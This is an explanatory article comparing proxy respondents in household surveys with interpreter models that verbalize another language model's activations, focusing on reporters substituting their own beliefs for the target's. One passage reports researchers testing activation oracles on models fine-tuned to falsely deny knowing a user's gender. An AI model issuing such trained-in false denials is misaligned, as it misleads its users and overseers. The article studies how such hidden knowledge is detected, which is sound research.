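# Proxy Reporting Error When One Model Describes Another Model's Knowledge

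## Proxy respondents in surveys and interpreter models in AI research

Household surveys often let one person answer questions about another. The person who answers, usually a member of the same household, is the proxy respondent, and the person described is the target. In the past few years, AI researchers have set up a similar arrangement between language models. One model, the interpreter, describes in words what another model, also called the target, knows or represents internally. Research papers also call the interpreter a verbalizer, decoder, activation oracle or explainer. The term "reporter" covers both proxy respondents and interpreters.

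A reporter asked about a target's beliefs can answer from its own. Suppose an interviewer asks a woman whether her husband, who is out, has read a novel in the past year. The couple never talk about books. She reads a novel a month, so she starts from that, allows for his longer working hours, and says yes, but he has not read one since school. According to *Predicting Others' Behavioral Frequencies*, by Bickart, Phillips and colleagues, people who can recall neither particular occasions nor a general rate for someone else may anchor on their own behavior or preferences and adjust from there. The paper credits this idea to Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale in 1986.

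Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, deliberately produced the same error in a language model. They invented a set of people and gave each one a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They trained an interpreter on biographies of these people and interviews with them. The target, a copy of the open model Llama 3, was not trained on this material. They then ran the target on text containing the invented names, passed its internal state to the interpreter, and asked the interpreter about the people. The target had never learned the invented facts, so a faithful description of it would have contained none of them. The interpreter still gave some of these facts for each of the six attributes.

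Both cases are examples of own-belief substitution, in which the reporter gives its own belief as though it were the target's. The error is easy to miss because it produces correct answers whenever the reporter and the target believe the same thing. If the husband had been a novel reader too, his wife's guess would have looked like knowledge of him. Only disagreement items, questions on which the reporter's own answer differs from the target's, can reveal the substitution.

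### Why surveys accept proxies, and how often

Surveys use proxy respondents for people who cannot answer for themselves because of age or illness, since leaving them out biases the estimates. Proxies also save the time and money needed to reach each person who could answer. Triplett (2010), in *Can Your Spouse Accurately Report Your Activities?*, points out that a single contact covering a whole household brings a larger sample, a better response rate and a lower cost. The proxy may also know more than the target about some subjects. Triplett's examples are the family member who pays the bills and the one who cooks most of the meals.

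Proxy interviews also reduce dropout in surveys that follow the same people for years. The Health and Retirement Study (2021), which follows aging Americans, offers a proxy interview, usually with a spouse or another relative, when someone is unable or unwilling to take part. Without these interviews, the remaining sample would become less and less representative of the population as people dropped out.

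The Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate, relies on proxies by design. The Census Bureau's interviewers try to contact one person in each of about 60,000 households, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CPS Response Rates*. That person answers the employment questions for every household member aged 16 or over. In the early 2010s, *Are proxy interviews associated with biased earnings reports?* put the proxy share at nearly half of adult interviews. The share looks similar in the January 2024 survey, at about 49 percent of the records that show a source. Voxdash's tabulation of that survey, *labor force information collected by self or proxy response*, attributes 31.6 percent of 126,802 records to a proxy and 32.7 percent to the person concerned. Almost all the remaining records carry the code −1 in place of a source.

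Interviewers for the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), which the Census Bureau uses to track earnings and government benefits, try by contrast to speak to every adult in the household. They accept a proxy only for someone who is absent, unable or unwilling, as the Census Bureau working paper *Proxy Reports* explains. Proxies are still common. Bickart and colleagues, citing a 1987 source, report that proxies answered for about 45 percent of people in any one round of interviews. *Are proxy interviews associated with biased earnings reports?* puts the share at roughly one-third of adult interviews a quarter of a century later.

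The share of SIPP respondents with proxy reports also depends on the length of the period measured. In the panel of households that began in 2004, proxies reported earnings for about half of the respondents in at least one month of the year, for about a third in more than six months, and for 16 percent in all twelve. Proxies were much more common for married people, only 38 percent of whom reported their own earnings all year, compared with 75 percent of single people.

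A survey can also switch from one policy to the other. The Survey of Public Participation in the Arts, a supplement to the CPS, asks Americans about concerts, museums, reading and other leisure. In 2002 its interviewers accepted a proxy only after four call attempts. In 2008 the survey accepted reports from spouses and partners from the start for many of its questions, and Triplett counts 5,926 such reports among its 18,444 adult records.

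The motives for accepting proxies have not weakened since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes rising collection costs for the CPS and a public that is harder to reach and more reluctant to take part. In November 2025 the survey's response rate was 64 percent, the lowest in recent history, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*

### What an activation is

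A proxy respondent knows the target from shared meals and conversations, whereas most interpreter models receive a list of numbers from inside the target model.

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. At every layer the model updates each list, partly by drawing on the lists for other tokens in the text. An activation is the list that the model has computed at one layer for one piece of text, often a single token. In the notation of Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, layer $\ell$ turns the activations $h^{\ell-1}$ into $h^{\ell}$ in two steps:

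$$\hat{h}^{\ell} = \mathrm{MSA}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}) + h^{\ell-1}, \qquad h^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat{h}^{\ell}) + \hat{h}^{\ell}$$

The attention step, MSA, moves information between tokens, and the MLP step transforms each token's list of numbers separately. Both steps add their results to the existing numbers, so the list is a running total. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

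People can't understand the numbers just by looking at them. Interpreting them is one of the tasks of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior. An older tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations. It can only sort them into categories chosen in advance, whereas a description in ordinary language isn't limited to those categories. Researchers hope such descriptions will contain privileged information, which is information about a model that is available from its internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

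### How an activation gets into a second model

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Run the target on some text and save the activation at a chosen layer and token.
2. Write a prompt for the interpreter that contains a placeholder token and a question or instruction about it.
3. Run the interpreter on this prompt up to a chosen layer, and there replace the placeholder's activation with the saved one.
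4. Let the interpreter's computation continue from that point and generate an answer, token by token.

The interpreter's prompt contains a placeholder instead of the text that the target read. In one prompt from Chen and colleagues, the words "Please repeat the previous message" follow the placeholder. Language models can already repeat or summarize a passage on request, and the method uses this ability by putting an activation where the passage would be. The activation can go into a different layer from the one it came from. Chen and colleagues suspect that this works because every layer adds to the same running total, which would keep the format of activations similar across layers.

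When target and interpreter are different models, their lists may differ in length and format, and something has to translate. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, write the general operation as

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the target's activation at layer $\ell$ and token $i$, $f$ translates it for the interpreter, and the left-hand side is the slot in the interpreter that receives the result. If the two models are identical, $f$ can leave the activation unchanged.

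*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which presents a single interpreter for several different models, notes that most trained interpreters explain only the activations of the model they started from. The interpreter is therefore often a modified copy of the model it describes. Further training of either one can still make their knowledge differ, as it did with the invented biographies.

### Kinds of interpreter

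The simplest interpreters are ordinary language models without extra training for the task. Patchscopes and SelfIE insert the activation into such a model and rely on the wording of the prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest prompts such as "Tell me facts about X", with the activation in the position of X, to check whether the target has identified whom or what a name refers to. They also caution that the computation after the insertion can add information that the activation did not contain.

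Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, train the interpreter instead. They fine-tune a language model on activations paired with questions and answers, much as developers teach a model to read images by asking it about pictures. Training requires known answers, which come from the target's system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. For example, a system prompt might tell the target to act like a pirate. The interpreter receives activations from the conversation and a question about how the target is behaving, and learns to give the answer that the instructions imply.

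Activation oracles extend this recipe to more varied material. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million training examples. Besides questions about system prompts, these included yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets, and exercises in predicting the tokens just before or after the ones behind the activations. A prompt for the oracle gives the layer number, then a row of question marks as placeholders, then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The inserted activation does not replace the one at the placeholder. Karvonen and colleagues add it, at matching size:

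$$a_{\text{new}} = a + \frac{\|a\|}{\|t\|}\, t$$

where $t$ is the target's activation, $a$ is the interpreter's own activation at that placeholder, and the double bars stand for the overall size of a list. They chose addition because replacement made the activations grow excessively during training.

Training a natural language autoencoder does not require known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) pair an interpreter that turns an activation into text with a second model that turns the text back into an activation. They reward the interpreter when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The interpreter's prompt is fixed, so a user reads its explanation rather than asking it questions. These explanations can include confabulations, which are specific claims that nothing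 in the evidence supports. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows an explanation that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that does not contain it. A confabulation need not come from the interpreter's own beliefs, so it is not always own-belief substitution.

Researchers can also give an interpreter a transcript of the target's inputs and outputs, instead of its activations, and ask what the target knows. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares this type of monitor with one that reads activations. Under the paper's definitions, activations can give an advantage only where they support a conclusion that the input does not, such as one about a secret that the target learned in fine-tuning and that never comes up in its conversations.

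As a control, Li and colleagues give a model the target's input text and the question but no activation. Its score serves as a no-access baseline, showing how well a reporter can do without seeing the target's internal state. If an interpreter that reads activations scores no higher, the comparison provides no evidence that it uses privileged information.

### Corresponding parts, agreement and accuracy

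The table lists what plays each part in the two fields.

| Part | Household surveys | Interpreter research |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The absent household member | The model under study |
| Reporter | The proxy respondent, often a spouse | The interpreter |
| Evidence | What the proxy has seen, heard or discussed with the target | An activation from the target, or a transcript of its inputs and outputs |
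| Self-report | The absent person's own answer to the question | The target's own answer to the question |
| Record | A tax file, a computer log or a diary | Knowledge that researchers deliberately trained into the target, or instructions they gave it |

The last two rows supply different standards for judging a reporter. Agreement is the match between the reporter's answer and the target's self-report. Accuracy is the match between an answer and an independent standard such as a record, and it applies to self-reports as much as to proxy reports. For a numerical question, write $p$ for the reporter's answer, $s$ for the self-report and $r$ for the record. Then

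$$p - r = (p - s) + (s - r)$$

so the reporter's error is its difference from the self-report plus the self-report's own error. A study of agreement observes only the first of these two terms.

An experiment by Bickart and colleagues measured all three quantities. Couples came to a laboratory, where each partner spent twenty minutes alone at a computer looking through hotels, restaurants and activities for a vacation they might win. The software logged every option each person opened. After the couple planned the trip together, each partner reported how many options they had examined and how many the other had. Suppose the log shows that a man opened twelve restaurant pages, but he and his partner both report nine. They agree, but both are off by three. If she had reported twelve, she would have been accurate but disagreed with him.

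Most surveys have no such log. The Census Bureau study *Is a Proxy Response Good Enough?* treats it as an open question whether a proxy's answers agree with what each household member would report. In the arts survey, Triplett found small differences between estimates with and without the partners' reports, but could not tell which estimates were right.

With models, researchers can build a target that an interpreter can describe accurately only by disagreeing with it. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to treat every user as one particular gender and to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Because the researchers trained in both behaviors, the correct answer is known and the denial is known to be false. An interpreter that names the gender correctly contradicts the target, while one that repeats the denial agrees with the target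 but is wrong.

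## How a reporter's own beliefs enter the answer

A proxy respondent seldom has the answer ready and has to build it from what comes to mind. This can include remembered episodes, general knowledge of the target, the proxy's own behavior, and base rates (typical figures for people like the target).

A woman who is asked about her husband's reading might remember him with a paperback on a train. Bickart and colleagues, drawing on memory research, explain that people tend to remember rare, irregular or distinctive events individually, but merge regular and similar events into a rate ("twice a week") or an impression ("not often"). The question's wording also matters, because "How many times...?" prompts people to count episodes and "How often...?" prompts them to estimate. Proxies also remember more of what the target told them than of what they saw or overheard, probably because speakers fit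 what they say to the listener.

If no episode comes to mind, the woman can reason from her husband's character. He is restless and prefers films. Bickart and colleagues cite experiments by Schwarz and Wellens in which people relied more on such impressions when answering for someone else than for themselves. She may also know that few of the men he works with read novels, which gives her a base rate. She also has her own reading habits, which come to mind more easily than anything she knows about him.

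An interpreter has rough counterparts to all four. The activation is its evidence about this target on this occasion, much like a remembered episode. Training on many activations from one target can give the interpreter general knowledge of that target. Its own belief is the answer it would give if no target were mentioned, and the base rate is the answer most language models would give.

*An anchoring and adjustment model of spousal predictions* (Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale, 1986) proposes that people predict a spouse's preferences by starting from their own and adjusting for differences between them. A wife who reads a novel a month would start from that figure when estimating how much her husband reads. If she knows little about how they differ, she has no reason to adjust far, and her estimate stays close to her own answer. Even couples find it hard to know their differences. Spouses' predictions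 of each other's preferences for new product concepts correlated at only .27 with the real preferences.

In psychology, projection is any influence that a judge's own answer has on their description of someone else. It varies in degree, and own-belief substitution is the most extreme form.

### A regression that separates the sources

A regression can estimate how much each source contributes. Fitted over many questions or many pairs of people, it has the form

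$$P = b_0 + b_T T + b_S S + b_G G + e$$

Here $P$ is the report, $T$ is the target's own answer, and $S$ is the reporter's answer for itself (not the self-report, which was lowercase $s$ in the earlier equation). $G$ is a generic estimate, such as the average answer among people of the target's age and sex, and $e$ is whatever remains. The coefficient $b_T$ is the change in the report when $T$ changes by one unit and $S$ and $G$ stay the same. A perfectly faithful reporter has $b_T = 1$ and zeros elsewhere, while one that completely substitutes its own answer for the target's has $b_S = 1$ and zeros elsewhere.

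The regression includes the generic term $G$ because two people can resemble each other just by both being typical. A woman in her fifties who knows only that most people in their fifties own a car will describe most targets of that age correctly, and her answers will also match her own situation. Without $G$, the regression would split the effect of this stereotype between $b_T$ and $b_S$. For models, $G$ could be the most common answer among a set of unrelated models.

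The equation is a version of the truth-and-bias model, which the psychologists Tessa West and David Kenny published in 2011. In their model, both the truth and biases, such as the judge's own position, influence a judgment. They subtract the average of the truth from both the truth and the judgment, and center each bias variable on its own average. The constant $b_0$ then equals the average amount by which reporters overstate or understate. A wife might follow every rise and fall in her husband's mood, so that $b_T = 1$, and still rate him half a point too cheerful every time. "Truth" means whichever standard the researcher picks, so $b_T$ measures agreement when $T$ is the self-report and accuracy when $T$ is a record.

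The regression can separate the effects of $T$ and $S$ only if the data contain disagreement items. If the reporter and the target give the same answer to every question, $T$ and $S$ are the same variable. Errors in $T$ also distort the estimates. Suppose a man understates his low mood on a questionnaire, and his wife, who feels low for the same reasons, reports his mood correctly. Her report will then be closer to her own mood than to his self-report, and $b_S$ will be too high.

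### How much agreement a reporter gets for free

Put $P$, $T$ and $S$ on a standard scale, with mean zero and variance one, and leave $G$ aside. Multiplying the equation by $T$ and averaging gives the correlation between report and self-report:

$$\mathrm{corr}(P, T) = b_T + b_S\,\rho, \qquad \rho = \mathrm{corr}(T, S)$$

Here $\rho$ is the real similarity of the pair. A reporter that gives its own answer has $b_T = 0$ and $b_S = 1$, so its agreement with the target equals $\rho$. If partners' tastes correlate at .6 across many couples, their reports about each other can correlate at .6 with the other's actual tastes even if neither partner has paid attention to the other.

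The same thing happens with yes-or-no questions. Suppose an interpreter and its target would give the same answer to 800 of 1,000 questions. If the interpreter always reports its own answer as the target's, it is right on those 800 and scores 80 percent. Another interpreter reads the target correctly on a random quarter of the questions and reports its own answer on the rest. It is also right on all 800, plus 50 of the 200 questions where it and the target disagree, so it scores 85 percent overall but only 25 percent on the disagreements.

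In general, if the two models agree on a share $a$ of the questions and the interpreter reads the target on a random share $q$, the overall score is

$$a + (1-a)\,q$$

The more often the two models agree, the less the interpreter's overall score depends on whether it reads the other model at all. At 95 percent agreement, the interpreter scores 96.25 percent if it reads the other model on a quarter of the questions and 95 percent if it reads it on none.

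The score on disagreement items can also mislead researchers who look only at that score. An interpreter that never reads the target but randomly flips its own answer a quarter of the time also gets 25 percent of these items right. Researchers can detect the flipping from the errors it causes on questions where the two models agree.

| Interpreter | 800 agreement items | 200 disagreement items | All 1,000 |
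|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives its own answer | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Reads the target on a random quarter, otherwise gives its own answer | 100% | 25% | 85% |
| Never reads the target, flips its own answer on a random quarter | 75% | 25% | 65% |

These scores translate directly into the regression. Code yes as 1 and no as 0, and let $x$ be the share correct on agreement items and $y$ the share correct on disagreement items. If errors are equally common for yes and no answers, then

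$$b_T = x + y - 1, \qquad b_S = x - y$$

The interpreter that reads a quarter of the questions has $b_T = .25$ and $b_S = .75$. The one that flips answers has $b_S = .5$ and $b_T = 0$, as expected for an interpreter with no information about the target.

### Projection between spouses

Schul and Vinokur (2000), in *Projection in Person Perception Among Spouses*, estimated such weights for couples in Michigan, using data from JOBS II, an experiment with a program that helped unemployed people find work. The job seekers were the targets and their partners were the reporters. In 627 couples who lived together, both partners filled in questionnaires twice, 18 months apart. The targets rated their own symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. In the second round, the reporters rated the target's symptoms as well as their own. They used an 11-item scale for themselves and an 18-item scale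 for the target, so the match between the two ratings is less likely to come from a habit of ticking high or low numbers on one scale.

The reporter's own depression had a standardized weight of .50 in the description of the target, slightly more than the .42 for the target's self-report. The partners' own ratings correlated at .29, but the regression accounts for this similarity. Schul and Vinokur wanted to extend a smaller study by Murray, Holmes and Griffin, who found the two weights about equal in 82 couples' ratings of each other's personality traits.

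A simpler table in the same paper divides 727 couples at the median, so that each person counts as more or less depressed than most. (The regression had excluded couples with missing answers.) Reporters put the target in the same half as the target's self-report in 66 percent of cases. The overall figure hides a large difference:

| Reporter's own rating and target's self-report | Couples | Target classified correctly |
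|---|---|---|
| In the same half | 423 | 83% |
| In different halves | 304 | 42% |

When the partners differed, the reporters were right less than half the time. They still knew something about the target, because they did better than if they had always given their own half of the scale, which would have scored 58 percent overall and zero on the couples who differed. The formulas for yes-or-no questions give a weight of about .25 on the target's state and about .41 on the reporter's own. Splitting the scale at the median is crude, since two people just either side of it count as different, but it leads to the same conclusion as the full regression.

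Schul and Vinokur then asked whether projection depends on how alike the partners are on the subject in question. They took 227 of the couples, a sample that deliberately included many in which someone had reported signs of depression in the target, and compared 20 measures. A selection:

| Measure | Similarity of partners | Weight on target's self-report | Weight on reporter's own answer | Agreement |
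|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours the person wants to work | .02 | .71 | .04 | .72 |
| Job stress | .02 | .57 | .13 | .57 |
| Depression (11 items) | .34 | .46 | .36 | .58 |
| Relationship strain | .37 | .21 | .60 | .44 |
| Relationship satisfaction | .59 | .24 | .67 | .64 |
| Financial strain | .66 | .27 | .62 | .68 |

Across all 20 measures, similarity between partners correlated at .88 with the weight on the reporter's own answer and at −.60 with the weight on the target's self-report. Partners projected more, and tracked each other's self-reports less, on measures where they were more alike.

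Agreement is similar for desired working hours (.72) and financial strain (.68), although its sources differ. By the formula above, almost all of the .72 comes from knowledge of the target. For financial strain, the reporter's own answer contributes .62 × .66, or .41, leaving only .27 for the target's self-report. Schul and Vinokur point out that couples will therefore rarely discover that they project, because they do it on subjects where projection usually gives an acceptable answer.

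The comparison has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge. The measures with high similarity are mostly about things the couple share, such as the household's money. A wife asked how hard her husband finds it to live on their joint income may reasonably take the question to be about them both. Similarity and shared subject matter go together in these data, so we can't tell from the .88 which one drives projection. Depression is a better test because people can tell their own mood from someone else's, and the reporter's own answer still carried substantial weight there.

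Schul and Vinokur also doubt that anchoring and adjustment is the whole mechanism. Several of their measures cover specific symptoms, which leaves less room for reporters to start from their own overall level. They think reporters' own states affect how they interpret the episodes they remember. For example, a depressed woman who recalls her husband sitting silently at dinner is more likely to read his silence as sadness. If they are right, a reporter can use real evidence about the target and still project. An interpreter could do the same if it responds to an activation but resolves whatever is unclear in it with its own associations.

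### When projection is a sensible guess

Psychologists long treated projection as simply a mistake. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) reported four studies in which people thought their own choices were relatively common and that different choices revealed more about the person who made them. People who said yes to a question gave higher estimates of how many others would say yes than people who said no. The two groups' estimates could not both be right, so the difference looked like proof of bias.

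The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected that both groups could be reasoning correctly from different evidence. A person's own answer is a sample of one from the population. Suppose someone considers every share of people who might like a film, from 0 to 100 percent, equally likely. By Bayes's rule, the expected share is two-thirds after one person who likes it and one-third after one who doesn't. The estimates of a fan and a non-fan who know only their own taste should therefore differ by 33 percentage points. As Dawes (1999) put it, correlation is symmetric. If common traits are likely to turn up in a given individual, then a trait found in one individual, including oneself, is likely to be common.

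In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) had 122 students agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry", and estimate the percentage of the general population that would agree. The students' estimates correlated at .35 with their own answers. Projecting their own answers onto others made the estimates slightly more accurate. The estimates correlated at .07 with the real percentages, but at only .01 after controlling for the students' own answers.

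The students still projected their own answers onto others too much. Krueger and Clement measured the excess by correlating each student's own answers with the errors in that student's estimates. The correlation is positive when students overestimate agreement mainly on the statements they endorse, and it averaged .16. Neither explaining the bias beforehand nor showing the true percentage after every estimate reduced the excess. Students with more typical answers also did not project more, as the correlation between typicality and projection across students was .003.

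Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with Dawes's account. Students learned how one randomly chosen person had answered a statement about being hurt by criticism, then estimated how many people would agree with it. By Bayes's rule, two opposite answers cancel out, so students whose answer differed from the other person's should have estimated 50 percent. Those who agreed when the other person disagreed estimated 59 percent, and those who disagreed when the other person agreed estimated 47 percent. A student's own answer moved the estimate by 21 points, and the other person's moved it by less than 10. In another experiment, the bias persisted even when 20 randomly chosen people all gave the same answer.

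These studies concern whole populations, while a reporter describes one target. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, covered both cases. He asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average fellow graduate student, or their own spouse, and calculated how much weight each person should have given their own attitudes. He found that 65 percent should have given them more weight than they did. People predicting American consumers gave their own attitudes too much weight in 63 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for fellow students and 24 percent for spouses. Predictions for spouses were also far more accurate than those for consumers, with correlations between predicted and real attitudes of .51 and .08.

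A short calculation explains why the right amount of projection depends on similarity. Suppose a reporter has nothing to go on but its own answer $S$, and predicts $wS$. On the standard scale, the average squared error is

$$1 - 2w\rho + w^2$$

which is smallest at $w = \rho$. The best weight on one's own answer thus equals the real similarity of the pair. Giving one's own answer unchanged ($w = 1$) beats ignoring it ($w = 0$) only if $\rho$ is above .5. A yes-or-no question allows no partial adjustment, so there a reporter without other evidence does best by giving its own answer whenever the pair agree more than half the time. In the 1,000-question example, a guesser that knew nothing else about the target would be right to do exactly that.

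A real reporter also has other evidence about the target, but Hoch found that people had trouble identifying what was useful and applying it consistently. This is why they often predicted better by relying on their own attitudes. *Why it is so hard to predict our partner's product preferences* reaches a similar conclusion about couples. When people received feedback about the target's attitudes to particular products, they adjusted how much they projected and took in the information, but then failed to use it. Familiarity with the target could also make their predictions worse.

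The argument for projection is therefore that it guesses well on average. This argument fails if the reporter is unusual. In an example from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, 30 percent of a group of college students believed that aliens with advanced technology exist, and those students thought about 60 percent of their peers agreed. The argument also fails if the questions cover areas where reporter and target differ. Suppose researchers suspect that training has changed a target's beliefs about one subject, and ask 1,000 questions about it on which interpreter and target agree only 30 percent of the time. An interpreter that always gives its own answer is now right 30 percent of the time instead of 80, and one that reads the target's answer on a random quarter of the questions and gives its own on the rest is right 47.5 percent of the time.

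Even when projection gives the right answer about the target, that answer contains no evidence from the target's internal state. Researchers could have obtained the same answer by asking the interpreter about itself.

### The curse of knowledge in language models

When people judge what someone else knows, projection takes a form called the curse of knowledge. People who know a fact find it hard to reason as though they did not, and they tend to overrate what others know. In *Do You Know Me?*, Gershoff and Johar (2006) had one friend in each of 109 pairs guess the other's ratings of 40 kinds of film. The friends who gave the ratings expected 64 percent of the guesses to be exactly right, but only 22 percent were. They also expected their friends to know half of the US state capitals, but the friends knew a quarter. Part of the error about tastes seems to come from wanting to be known, since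 people in closer friendships expected more accurate guesses but did not get them. Closeness made no difference to the error about capitals.

The standard test for the curse of knowledge in adults is a story by the psychologists Birch and Bloom. Yongsatianchot gave language models a version of it in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models* (in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Alice puts her violin in the blue container, one of four, and goes outside. Her sister moves the violin to another container and then rearranges the containers. The model gives the probability that Alice will look first in each container when she returns. In one condition the story mentions only that the violin went into another container, and in two others it names the container. Alice's belief is the same in every condition, so any shift in probability toward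 the violin's real location must come from the model's own knowledge.

In Birch and Bloom's original study, knowing the real location raised the probability that adults gave to it by 11 percentage points. GPT-5 showed no such curse of knowledge, giving about 100 percent to the blue container in every condition and at all three reasoning-length settings. Two older OpenAI models made other mistakes. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container only 12 to 35 percent and spread the rest across the other containers, as if the question were where the violin might be. GPT-4o gave the blue container 43 percent when the story did not name the new location and about 77 percent when it did, which is the opposite of the human bias.

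GPT-5's result is good evidence that a language model can keep its own knowledge apart from a character's when the text supplies both. A reader can deduce Alice's belief from the prompt, which includes where she left the violin and that she was outside when her sister moved it. An interpreter's prompt, by contrast, does not include what the target believes or which facts it never learned. In the regression's terms, a reader of the story is given $T$, while an interpreter has to estimate it from an activation. Where the activation is unclear, the interpreter's own knowledge can fill the gap. GPT-5 also has to set aside only one detail from the prompt, whereas an interpreter would have to set aside everything it learned in training that the target did not.

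Yongsatianchot also ran a version in which the prompt did not contain the answer and the models had to predict how average human participants would respond to the story. GPT-5 predicted that people would give the blue container 80 to 85 percent, but the real figures were 59 to 71 percent. Its prediction lay between its own answer of 100 percent and the human one, which is consistent with GPT-5 starting from its own answer and adjusting too little. GPT-5 may instead have relied on a base rate from the wrong kind of experiment. In 46 to 62 percent of cases, its written reasoning mentioned published findings, for example that 80 to 90 percent of people choose the original container, but those studies typically used two containers instead of four. The predictions alone can't show which explanation is right, because GPT-5's own answer and the generic estimate both lie above the human figures.

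## Surveys that question both the proxy and the absent person

Schul and Vinokur could separate knowledge from projection because both partners in each couple filled in a questionnaire. Most surveys question only one partner, so to judge whether proxies report well, researchers usually had to compare what proxies said about absent people with what other people said about themselves.

Jeffrey Moore of the Census Bureau reviewed these comparisons in 1988 and found that most were flawed because the proxies answered for people who were out, ill or unwilling to talk, and who may differ from those who answered for themselves. As he explained two years later in *Proxy Reports*, a difference between the two sets of answers may reflect a real difference between the two groups. He considered the common belief that proxies make more errors "at best unproven".

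Biggs (1992), in *Self/Proxy Respondent Rules and Data Quality*, uses employment to illustrate the problem. People with jobs are less likely to be at home when the interviewer calls. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 adults have jobs, and that the interviewer finds 40 percent of the workers and 80 percent of the others at home. The 560 people at home include 240 workers, so 43 percent of self-reports show a job. The 440 absent people include 360 workers, so 82 percent of proxy reports show one. The two rates differ by 39 percentage points even though every answer is correct.

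A recent study of disability has the same problem. In *Does who responds matter?*, Beuoy and Goddard (2025) pooled the 2010–2018 rounds of the National Health Interview Survey, with 134,330 adults. They counted people as disabled if they had at least "a lot of difficulty" with seeing, hearing, walking, remembering, self-care or communicating. Of the 1,940 people with a proxy, 54.3 percent were disabled, compared with 10.3 percent of those who answered for themselves. After adjusting for age, health, employment and six other characteristics, Beuoy and Goddard describe people with a proxy as 4.48 times more likely to be classed as disabled. But 4.48 is an odds ratio, which would raise a rate of 10.3 percent to about 34 percent, a little over three times as high.

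The survey allowed a proxy only when the person chosen for the interview was physically or mentally unable to respond, so disability was often the reason for having a proxy. Without adjustment the odds ratio is about 10, so the adjustment removes much of the gap. But people of the same age and employment status can still differ in whether they are able to sit through an interview. Beuoy and Goddard suggest that proxies may be quicker to report limitations they can see, and that people may play down their own because of stigma. Both explanations are plausible, but a large gap would also appear if everyone had answered accurately.

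Other researchers have tried to correct for selection statistically. *Differences in proxy-reported and patient-reported outcomes*, a study of Medicare beneficiaries, matched people with and without proxies on social characteristics and chronic conditions. People over 85 and people with dementia, for example, were more likely to have proxies and also had more limitations. Matching can only balance characteristics the survey recorded. *Response Errors in Labor Surveys* (1987) instead built selection into a statistical model of men's monthly earnings, and found signs of both substantial selection and real differences in reporting. Those results depend on the model's assumptions about what the men should have earned. A survey can avoid both problems by choosing at random who reports.

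### Letting chance choose the respondent

Mathiowetz and Groves (1985), in *The effects of respondent rules on health survey reports*, compared self-reports with proxy reports in a telephone version of the National Health Interview Survey. In half of the sampled households, the interviewer picked one adult at random and asked that person about their own health and the health of everyone else in the family. The adults who reported on themselves and the adults they reported on were both random samples, so their health should have been the same on average. Any difference between the reports had to come from how people reported or from who declined to take part.

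Most researchers expected self-reports to contain more illness. Checks against medical records had shown that people leave out many health events, so survey designers tended to treat a higher count as a more accurate one. Mathiowetz and Groves found the opposite pattern for most recent events. These figures come from their chapter in Thornberry's *An Experimental Comparison of Telephone and Personal Health Interview Surveys* (1987), and cover 1,345 self-reports and 1,795 proxy reports in families of two or more:

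| Measure | Self-reports | Proxy reports |
|---|---|---|
| Days in bed per 100 people per quarter | 102.1 | 226.9 |
| At least one day in bed in the past two weeks | 5.3% | 9.9% |
| At least one acute condition in the past two weeks | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| At least one dentist visit in the past two weeks | 6.2% | 8.1% |
| At least one chronic condition | 33.7% | 29.6% |
| At least one doctor visit in the past year | 75.7% | 73.2% |

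Proxies reported more than twice as many days in bed as people reported for themselves. Self-reports were higher only for chronic conditions, where the difference was statistically significant, and for some events over a whole year, where it was not.

Although respondents were chosen at random, men and adults under 25 were less likely to take part when chosen, so men made up 43.5 percent of the self-reports but 53.6 percent of the people described by proxies. After Mathiowetz and Groves adjusted for age and sex, the odds of at least one day in bed were still about twice as high in the proxy reports.

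Mathiowetz and Groves suspected that the questionnaire's format had affected the results. Face-to-face interviewers asked some questions about the whole family at once, such as whether anyone had gone to the dentist. Telephone interviewers asked about each person separately, which may have helped proxies remember. An earlier face-to-face experiment, in 1972, had suggested the opposite pattern. Interviewers alternated every two weeks between the usual rule, under which 67 percent of adults answered for themselves, and a stricter rule that raised the share to 96 percent. The stricter rule produced higher rates on eight of ten health measures, six of them significantly. Neither experiment compared the answers with medical records, and Mathiowetz and Groves called for replication.

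*Perceptions of Disability* (Lee, Mathiowetz and Tourangeau, 2004) compared self-reports and proxy reports of disability using randomly selected respondents. Interviewers telephoned 1,002 households with at least two people aged 40 or over and selected the one who had most recently had a birthday. They asked whether that person considered themselves, and then the other person, to have a disability. The rates were almost equal, at 16.2 percent in self-reports and 15.8 percent in proxy reports. About two weeks later, interviewers questioned 800 of the households again, speaking to the same person in half of them and the other person in the rest. This time self-reports gave 17.1 percent and proxy reports 12.0 percent. Lee and colleagues suspect that some households put forward the wrong person in the first round, which could have hidden a difference.

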